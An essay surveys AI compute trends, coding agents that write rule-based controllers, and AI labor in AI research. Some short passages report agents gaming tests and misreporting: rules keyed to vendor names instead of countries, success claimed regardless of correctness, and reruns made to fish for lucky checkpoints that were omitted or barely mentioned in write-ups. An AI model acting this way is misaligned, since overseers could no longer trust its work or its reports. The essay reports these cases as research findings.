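Many improvements come from better data. Patel and Han took the publicly known model design and the best public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold. The advantage of data may be smaller for large models, which have enough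 capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so it relied on the unpaid judgment of many readers. By 2025, a trained program predicted which pages would improve a model, so compute had replaced some of that human judgment. Both changes count as better algorithms in a compute-centric forecast.

### Training runs below 10²⁶

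Trends can also change. In *Perplexity and intelligence*, OpenAI published how well 13 of its pretrained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. A 2025 forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration. The error measure alone cannot separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods, and it does not count the people involved.

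Anthropic has since given a partial answer for its own models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, though a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

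Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if most of the compute goes into experiments. If a dollar buys 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is a guess, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $200 million, or around 5% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025. A forecast based on the final training run would then leave out most of the compute as well as the labor.

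Laws that rely on training compute have the same problem. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

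## Coding agents that write rules instead of training networks

XCON's engineers wrote and revised its rules by hand for years, while AlphaZero learned to play through a large training run. Since about 2025, researchers have also tried having coding agents write the rules. These agents are very large neural networks that write, run and revise programs over many steps, but the finished programs contain no neural network.

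### How an agent finds its rules

The builders of expert systems got their rules from interviews, but a coding agent can get much of its knowledge by running code and looking at the result. Monperrus (2026) calls this "learning by execution" in *Knowledge as Code*. In one example, an agent that had to automate the messaging application Telegram ran a short program to create a channel. It saw where the reply gave the new channel's identifier and wrote a program to extract it, so nobody had to explain the format. Monperrus studied records of 29,260 agent sessions and found that about a quarter of the lines that agents write are probes like this, written only to find something out.

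An agent can write a control program, one that chooses an action at every moment, in much the same way. Details vary between studies, but the loop usually goes like this:

1. The agent tries out actions to learn what each one does and what information the program will receive.
2. It writes a program that picks actions from that information.
3. It runs the program and saves the score, a log and sometimes a video.
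4. It looks for the cause of a failure in these records and edits the program.
5. It runs the new version, goes back to the old one if the score has dropped, and repeats from step 3 until the budget runs out.

The agent's own network stays the same, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to a network's connection strengths with experience. A coding agent can change the whole strategy with one edit to the rules, so it often needs less experience.

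### Breakout, from 387 to 864

Programmer Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a collection of simulated environments for testing learning algorithms. Running a neural network every time Weng wanted to check that the games worked correctly took too much computation, so Weng asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write programs that could play them without one. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes the results.

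In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The maximum score is 864. Codex first worked out which actions moved the paddle and where the console's memory stored the positions of the ball and paddle. Its program then predicted where the ball would land. If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling 3 pixels a step and moving 2 pixels to the right, it arrives in 20 steps, 40 pixels further right, unless it bounces off a side wall first.

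An early version scored 99 and a later one 387. The later version returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Weng thinks a person might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps of the log, found the loop, and added a rule. After a long time without points, the program would aim up to 12 pixels to one side of the landing point, then to the other. This raised the score to 507.

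The program still missed fast, low balls because the paddle ran too far ahead of them. Codex had it aim only three steps ahead in those cases, and the score rose to 839. Near the end of the game, the sideways aim that broke the loops also pulled the paddle away from the last few balls. Codex made the program phase out this offset as the ball approached and corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The final version scored 864 in each of three games.

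The program grew much as XCON did, starting with a general rule and gaining exceptions as failures revealed them. Codex later replaced the part that read the console's memory with one that found the ball, paddle and bricks by color in the screen image. This version scored 864 after 14,504 steps of play, but Weng warns against treating that as the amount of play needed to learn the game from images, because Codex had already found the strategy using the memory version.

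### The 2025 programs and what people gave them

A year earlier, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet spend about 20 rounds improving Python programs that play three Atari games. They compared the programs with networks trained by two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN and PPO.

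| Game | Python program | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 in 43 minutes | 20 in 10.1 hours | 19 in 2.4 hours |
| Breakout | 353 in 1.5 hours | 302 in 26.9 hours | 443 in 3.1 hours |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 in 36 minutes | 1,383 in 26.9 hours | 939 in 5.7 hours |

The times overstate the advantage of the Python programs. Kuang and colleagues note that a faster setup, with 32 copies of the game running at once, trains a network to a score of about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes. The times are also a poor measure of the computation that the language model used on its provider's machines.

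People also supplied a good deal of knowledge. The programs received a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so they didn't have to interpret the screen. The researchers divided each program into functions and described in English what each should do, including the value of each row of bricks and the advantage of tunneling through the wall. They also wrote feedback for different levels of performance, such as advice to position the paddle better. The Pong program never got past 7 points when the feedback covered only short stretches of play, but it reached 21 once the feedback covered full games. The model did work out some facts the researchers had left out, such as the position of Breakout's right wall, which it inferred from a ball that reversed direction there.

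By 2026 Codex could write its own functions and find the objects itself, but Weng still had to decide how to frame the task. When Weng simply asked for a program that solves Breakout, the results were mediocre. Scores improved after Weng asked for a whole loop with records, videos and tests.

### Walking robots and 342 unattended runs

Weng's next examples were simulated robots, including Ant, which has four legs and eight motorized joints. Codex began with a gait in which the left and right legs moved in opposite phase, and it averaged 2,291 points. A more complex rhythm and corrections for turning brought the score to 3,162. Codex then added planning. Before each action, the program simulates dozens of small variations on the gait a few steps into the future, picks the best and carries out only its first action. The finished program averaged about 6,000 points over five episodes, which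 Weng places in the range of common reinforcement-learning results. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, averaged 11,837.

According to Weng's log, the Ant program took 106,300 steps in the environment, but this apparently leaves out the steps it simulated to plan ahead. One version tried 48 variations of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. If later versions planned as much, the last 39,300 real steps involved about 15 million simulated ones. The program also needs an accurate simulator whenever it runs.

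Weng then tested the method on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark, running each game three times with screen images as input and three times with console memory, for 342 runs. Every agent got the same instructions and no further help. The instructions banned neural networks and reading the game's source code. Weng converted scores to a scale on which random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, then took the median across games.

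| Steps of play | Agents, screen images | Agents, console memory | PPO, two implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 | Clearly lower |
| About 10 million | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The agents learned faster than PPO at first, but PPO caught up. Using the better kind of input for each game, the agents' final median score is 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. Weng also reports 1.18 when only the best of six runs on each game counts, but that favors lucky runs. The agents did relatively well on games such as Tennis and Skiing, while PPO was much stronger on others, including Road Runner and Video Pinball. Weng acknowledges that the comparison counts steps of play but not the computation the agents used to read logs and write code.

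### Thirteen problems in fluid control

Active flow control means steering a moving fluid, for example by blowing jets from a cylinder to reduce its drag. Simulating a fluid takes a lot of computation, so a method that needs fewer trials is valuable. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) compared agent-written controllers with trained networks on 13 simulated problems. They gave both methods the same number of simulation steps, and counted the steps used in trials that an agent stopped early. They discarded any agent-written controller that contained a trained network, read hidden information or copied the simulator to look ahead. Weng's Ant program would probably have broken the rule against copying the simulator.

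The best agent-written controller beat the best of three reinforcement-learning algorithms on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. In a simulated turbulent channel, it cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. On a cylinder with jets, it did slightly worse than the best network. When Garnier and colleagues ran the cylinder simulation for 400 steps instead of the usual 80, a PPO network became unstable soon after the point where its training had ended. The agent's controller and a network trained with another algorithm both stayed stable.

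One controller uses jets to flatten the waves in a film of liquid running down a wall. For each jet, it combines the average, slope, curvature and last value of the upstream flow readings into one number. It waits 11 steps, about as long as a wave takes to travel from the sensors to the jet, and then pushes the opposite way. An engineer can check this logic. When the researchers increased the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the design and changed four numbers, including the delay, which went from 11 steps to 8.

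Other controllers are harder to read. The one for the cylinder contains a "learned vector" with a separate weight for every sensor reading, so it is close to a small trained model. The agent also had trouble using data from the entire flow around the cylinder, and the controller it found with that data was worse than the one it had built from the ordinary sensors.

Garnier and colleagues also compared several agents on the seven smaller problems. In the table, a score of 1 apparently matches the best trained network, and the token counts are for the falling film.

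| | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 244,000 | 255,000 | 57,000 | Not given |
| Reused input tokens | 21.0 million | 19 million | 2.3 million | Not given |
| Output tokens | 74,000 | 62,000 | 40,000 | Not given |
| Cost, falling film | $13.95 | $12.68 | $5.42 | Not given |
| Average cost, seven problems | $11.90 | $12.79 | About $8.95 | Not given |
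| Average score | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Twelve dollars would pay an engineer earning $200,000 a year for about seven minutes of work. The $12 excludes the cost of the simulations and of the researchers' work on the instructions and checks. Garnier and colleagues thank OpenAI for support during the experiments, which is relevant because its agent came first.

### Rules for computer systems

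Rules have a particular advantage inside operating systems and computer networks, where a program may have to make millions of decisions a second and a neural network is often too slow. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built PolicySmith to write such rules. They took its search method from systems like AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes many programs and the best become examples for the next round. They report that AlphaEvolve has been used for problems from mathematics to scheduling rules.

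Their main test was a web cache, a store of recently requested objects that must discard something when it is full. The researchers wrote a template with the facts a rule may use, such as an object's size and how often people have asked for it. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 rules in 20 rounds of 25. PolicySmith tested each rule on a record of real requests and put the two best so far into the next prompt. Under one winning rule, the cache discards the object with the fewest points. The rule gives an object 20 points for each past request, subtracts a point for every 300 units of time since the last one, and adds further bonuses and penalties.

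Dwivedula and colleagues ran this search eight times, each on a different record. Every winning rule did at least as well as 14 standard rules on the record used to find it. The rule above also beat all 14 on 48% of the 105 records in its collection, although one standard rule was better on average. One search took 5.5 hours on a single processor core and used 1.1 million tokens, and all eight cost about $7 in model fees. But the template listed every fact that earlier caching rules had used, so the search started from years of experts' work on features.

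PolicySmith also wrote rules for how fast Linux should send data over a network. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the system's safety check on the first try and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. Some of them used 98% of a test connection's capacity and others only 23%.

### Was maintenance the real problem?

Weng argues that many hand-written rules were capable enough but failed because they were too much work for people to maintain. Fixing one case breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Weng compares this work to spinning thread by hand and coding agents to spinning machines. An agent can save old successes as tests to catch edits that break them, and it can periodically rewrite accumulated patches as something simpler.

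This fits XCON, which worked well while engineers changed about half of its rules every year. It fits other cases less well. Cyc lacked far more knowledge than better upkeep would have supplied, and Stockfish's developers carefully maintained their hand-written evaluation, but a neural network still outclassed it.

The experiments also provide more evidence about building rules than about maintaining them. Atari games never change, whereas much of XCON's upkeep came from new products. The best evidence that upkeep takes little work is the falling-film controller's move from five jets to ten, but that was a single change to a short program. In Kuang and colleagues' study, the Pong program grew from 49 lines to 131 in 11 rounds, while the Breakout program grew from 95 to 134 and then shrank to 125. Nobody seems to have followed such a program for years. Weng expects that a program that only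 grows will become too tangled even for an agent to handle.

### Where the rules fall short

The game Montezuma's Revenge requires a long series of exact movements before it gives any points. One of Weng's agents scored 400 points, but its program followed a fixed route of 86 moves regardless of what happened on the screen. Weng thinks such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

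Perception is a broader limit. Weng can't imagine a pure Python program solving ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, and suggests using small networks for perception and rules for decisions. Several successful studies avoided the problem. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote one reusable program for each of 28 simulated robot environments, but the programs received exact information about every object. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tested agents on visual tasks and found that only 67% of their programs for perception tasks measured the image. Others contained values that the agent's neural network had already worked out from the image, so they would give the same answer for a different picture.

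Agents can also write rules that pass the tests without doing what was intended. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, had agents run a fictional company's business software and told them to order only from American vendors. One agent ignored the country recorded for each vendor and looked for words like "American" and "Northern" in the vendor's name. The code ran without errors, and agents almost always reported success whether or not their solution was right. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably more careful, but a wrong business rule still doesn't trigger an error message as a crash does. Some of Weng's early programs for a shooting game used the map and special cases for particular test runs, which later versions removed.

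There are still few independent tests of Weng's method. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) is the hardest. It tested agents on 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, against 1,920 human-written programs. The agents could choose opponents, study replays and revise their programs. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six games, and none of the seven agents tested came first in the other six. Five of Claude's wins were among the six games with the shortest rules.

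In a game called Dorado, the agent GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to second, mainly by spreading its miners better and concentrating upgrades on two heroes. Two other ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and it went back to its best version. On four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly, Yang and colleagues tripled its budget. It improved in two games, from 26th place to 19th and from 9th to 6th, and not at all in the others. More of an agent's time therefore doesn't always buy better rules. (Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, sponsored the study.)

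### When rules use less compute

Weng's comparison omits the agent's own computation. To include it, let *H* be the hours the agent works, κ the operations it uses per hour and *n* the number of times the finished program runs. Let *F* be the compute to train a network for the same task, and *c* the compute for one use. At equal performance, the rules need less compute in total when

κ*H* + *n* × *c*(rules) < *F* + *n* × *c*(network)

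If a network costs more per use than the rules, the rules come out ahead after

*n* = (κ*H* − *F*) / (*c*(network) − *c*(rules))

uses. None of these studies reports κ, but κ*H* is just the agent's total compute, which its tokens roughly determine. On the falling film, Codex processed 318,000 new tokens. (The reused ones are cheap because the provider stores the results of reading them.) OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's size. If each token takes 10¹² operations, the agent used about 3 × 10¹⁷, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Weng gives no token counts, so the estimates below use the same number for every task.

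For Breakout, the standard Atari network takes about 2 × 10⁷ operations to choose an action. PPO goes over its experience about four times, and each pass costs roughly three times as much as choosing an action. Training on 10 million decisions therefore takes about

13 × 2 × 10⁷ × 10⁷ = 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The rules need about 10⁵ operations to scan the screen. The other rows use guesses for the size of the network, the number of operations needed to simulate one step of Ant (3 × 10⁵), and the length of a language model's answer (2,000 tokens per move).

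| Task | What the rules replace | *F* | *c*(network) | *c*(rules) | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text game | Language model called at every move | 0, already trained | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 150 |
| Breakout from images | Network trained with PPO | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Falling film | Small trained network | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁴ | 10³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Ant with planning | Small trained network | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 10⁸ | Never |

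Rules save the most money when they replace a language model that would otherwise run at every move. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash for single-player text games earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while running GPT-5.2 at two effort levels cost $640. The near-zero figure excludes the cost of writing the programs, which was $12 each, so $640 would pay for 53 of them. Murphy is less hopeful about games against opponents, where a fixed program has trouble with strategy.

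In Breakout, 15 billion decisions take 32 years of continuous play at 15 decisions a second. A test server making a million decisions a second would make that many in about four hours, so rules suit Weng's original purpose well. The result also depends on counting only one successful training run. A team that needs 100 runs to find good settings uses 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, nearly as many as the agent.

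The result is reversed for the falling film. At 20 decisions a second, the rules would take about 25,000 years to save as much compute as the agent used, because the network they replace is so small. Both methods use the same compute for simulations, so the comparison leaves it out. But the agent's work cost only $14 and gave engineers a controller they could read, so few of them would choose by counting operations. The planning program for Ant uses hundreds of times more compute per decision than a network, so it can never make up for the compute the agent used.

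### The compute that trained the agent

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the agent's own model. GPT-5.5's training compute is not public, but if it was 10²⁶ operations, counting all of it toward one Breakout program would multiply the program's compute by about 300 million, which no set of rules could justify. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone deciding what to do today, since the model exists whether or not it writes the program.

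Another method is to divide the training cost among all the model's uses. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute for research and training in 2025 for every dollar it spent on compute for serving customers, so the agent's compute should be multiplied by about 2.5. This raises Breakout's break-even point from 15 billion decisions to about 38 billion, a much smaller change than the uncertainty about operations per token. Comparisons in dollars probably already include some of the research and training cost, because developers set their prices partly to recover it.

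Dividing up the training cost doesn't work for estimating when agent-written rules could first have appeared. That estimate has to count the whole training run, because nobody could have bought a small share of GPT-5.4 in 2016. In that respect the method depends on large amounts of compute, as one would expect from Sutton's essay, even though the programs it produces are about the size a person would write by hand.

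The agent's model also depends on earlier human work. Weng did not tell Codex to use a rhythmic gait or to plan ahead, but both are standard techniques in robotics, and GPT-5.4's training data presumably described them. A network that starts from random connection strengths lacks this knowledge. *H* counts only the agent's hours, so it leaves out the years people spent developing and describing those techniques. This earlier human work matters less in Tsinghua's contest games because the organizers invent a new game each year, though the agents could still use general ideas about strategy and a reference program for each game.

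## AI labor and compute in AI research

The companies that build coding agents also use them to improve AI itself, for example by looking for better training techniques. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, so cheap AI labor could matter a great deal to AI research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though that is an upper bound and assumes cheap models.

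Nobody knows whether a new training method works until someone trains a model with it, which takes chips. If AI agents with good judgment can skip some of these experiments, research could speed up greatly without more chips. Otherwise the agents will spend most of their time waiting for results.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

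Y = (*a*K^*r* + (1 − *a*)L^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here Y is the output of research, K is the compute for experiments, L is labor, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much compute matters. The number *r* sets the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1 − *r*)

The elasticity is 0.5 if *r* is −1 and 2 if *r* is 0.5. The formula divides by zero at *r* = 0, but as *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches K^*a* × L^(1−*a*), which has an elasticity of 1. Greenblatt's formula for software progress has this form.

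Measure K, L and Y relative to their present levels, so that all three start at 1, and let *a* be 0.5. If labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, output becomes

- 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2 at an elasticity of 0.5,
- √100 = 10 at an elasticity of 1,
- (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30 at an elasticity of 2.

| Labor multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
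| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double output, because the experiments limit it. Economists call inputs with an elasticity below 1 complements and those with an elasticity above 1 substitutes.

The table assumes that the extra labor uses no compute, but AI labor runs on chips that could have run experiments. Suppose a laboratory has to give its agents half of its compute to get a hundred times as much labor. At an elasticity of 2, output still rises 29-fold, and at 1 it rises sevenfold. At 0.5, output falls slightly, to 1/(0.5/0.5 + 0.5/100) = 0.995 of its original level. At that elasticity, the laboratory would do better giving the agents about 7% of its compute, which would multiply labor by 13 and output by about 1.7.

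Better models make it easier to replace human knowledge engineering with computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes AI researchers who share a fixed stock of compute. It distinguishes gains in efficiency, which get more research out of each chip, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. But the paper's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't be used to estimate how much experiments slow research.

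### Two estimates from the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what four laboratories had bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They reasoned that a laboratory that keeps its costs down will shift toward compute when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, and that the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other:

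ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of an operation) + constant

At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory would use four times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year, though the years they list add up to only 25. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

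The first version gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and labor looked like good substitutes. The second version measures a laboratory's research compute by how many training runs of the largest current size it could run, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

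An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in one year the price of an operation halves, wages stay the same, the largest training runs become four times as big, and a laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher. Measured in operations, the relative price of compute halved and its use per researcher quadrupled, so the elasticity is 2. Measured in full-size experiments, the price doubled, because each experiment takes four times as many operations at half the price. The number of experiments per researcher stayed the same, so the elasticity is 0.

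Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on the assumed one-to-three ratio, which makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year. That ratio may be far off for recent years, since a single training run now seems to use only a small share of Anthropic's research compute.

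The first result is also less stable than it looks. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the original estimate is above it.

That matters because they wanted to know whether AI could set off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run, the extra researchers find still better algorithms, and progress runs away without any new chips. In their model, the speed of improvement depends on

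(efficiency so far)^φ × (research effort)^λ

where φ says whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. If the elasticity is above 1, progress runs away when φ + λ is more than 1. If it is below 1, experiments cap the research effort, and φ alone has to be more than 1. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Computer chips point the same way, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) quotes an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

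### Judgment that saves experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the trade between judgment and compute more directly in *TasteVal*. Their eight tasks include selecting training text and training small language models. The AI model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

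A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, so its choice of experiments let it use less than half of the expert's compute. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The uncertainty for any one model is large, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5.

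An average run cost $282 when Opus 5.5 did the work, including the chip, and $9,123 when an expert did it, mostly for salary. At $2.50 an hour, the chip accounted for at most $100 of each. Most of the money in these small projects therefore went to labor, even when the labor was AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace more experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments instead of waiting. It planned more carefully, wrote down numerical predictions and read more of the literature. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, for 53% more money. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Their cost figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved about $28 of chip time. But if the same amount of thinking saved the same share of a larger project, it would pay for itself once the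 experiments cost more than about $500, and frontier experiments cost far more than that.

The tasks were also easier than real research because each had a clear score that the model could check at any time. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The leading models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

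An AI grader checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts, like the better models, combined published techniques. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute to invent a new one.

OpenAI's staff have given another kind of estimate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher in a survey would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its people, to keep coding agents. If research output follows K^*a* × L^(1−*a*), the two losses are equal when

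0.7^*a* = 0.6^(1−*a*), so *a* ≈ 0.59.

By this estimate, compute matters somewhat more than labor, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives labor slightly more weight. The estimate also implies that agents raise a team's output by about 23%, since 1/0.7^0.59 ≈ 1.23. Both the 0.59 exponent and the 23% gain are rough, because the question was hypothetical, only 101 people answered, and the formula assumes an elasticity of 1.

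### What agents accomplished in 2026

The survey comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

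At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, more than many researchers earn. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it also gives up other uses of the chips that run them.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, though researchers complained about the agents' judgment. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI report found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the available compute had also grown substantially,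 so nobody can tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a method, rather than complete delegated tasks, by asking them to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time, worth about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour.

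Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% after adjusting for training time, and Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier ones. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, and Owen and Bye count it as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

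People then have to check everything, which uses up some of the labor the agents were supposed to save. Compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the agents used some of it on pointless reruns. A shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle either, since newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still did not match it.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no published answers. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on each. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The study covered only two cases, and the graders knew whose work they were judging,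 so they may have been harsh. Still, research judgment lagged behind engineering, as it did in Epoch AI's study.

Agents have done best at optimizing things that are easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites TTT-Discover, an AI system that improved a piece of chip code from the protein-folding program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. Experts said its strategy resembled the best human one but was better executed. The article contrasts this with deeper human work such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's connection strengths, which cut the training time of a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

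### The dispute over compute

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI systems already automate a major part of AI research and speed up everybody who works on it. Part of his evidence is that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since found that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

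Others expect much more than a speedup. Whitfill and Wu mention Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called the prospect of an intelligence explosion "compelling", and two former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote influential forecasts of one. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the estimated chance of a runaway driven by research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as fast on frontier projects as on their one-chip tasks.

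The most detailed outside evidence on a real laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers.

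METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

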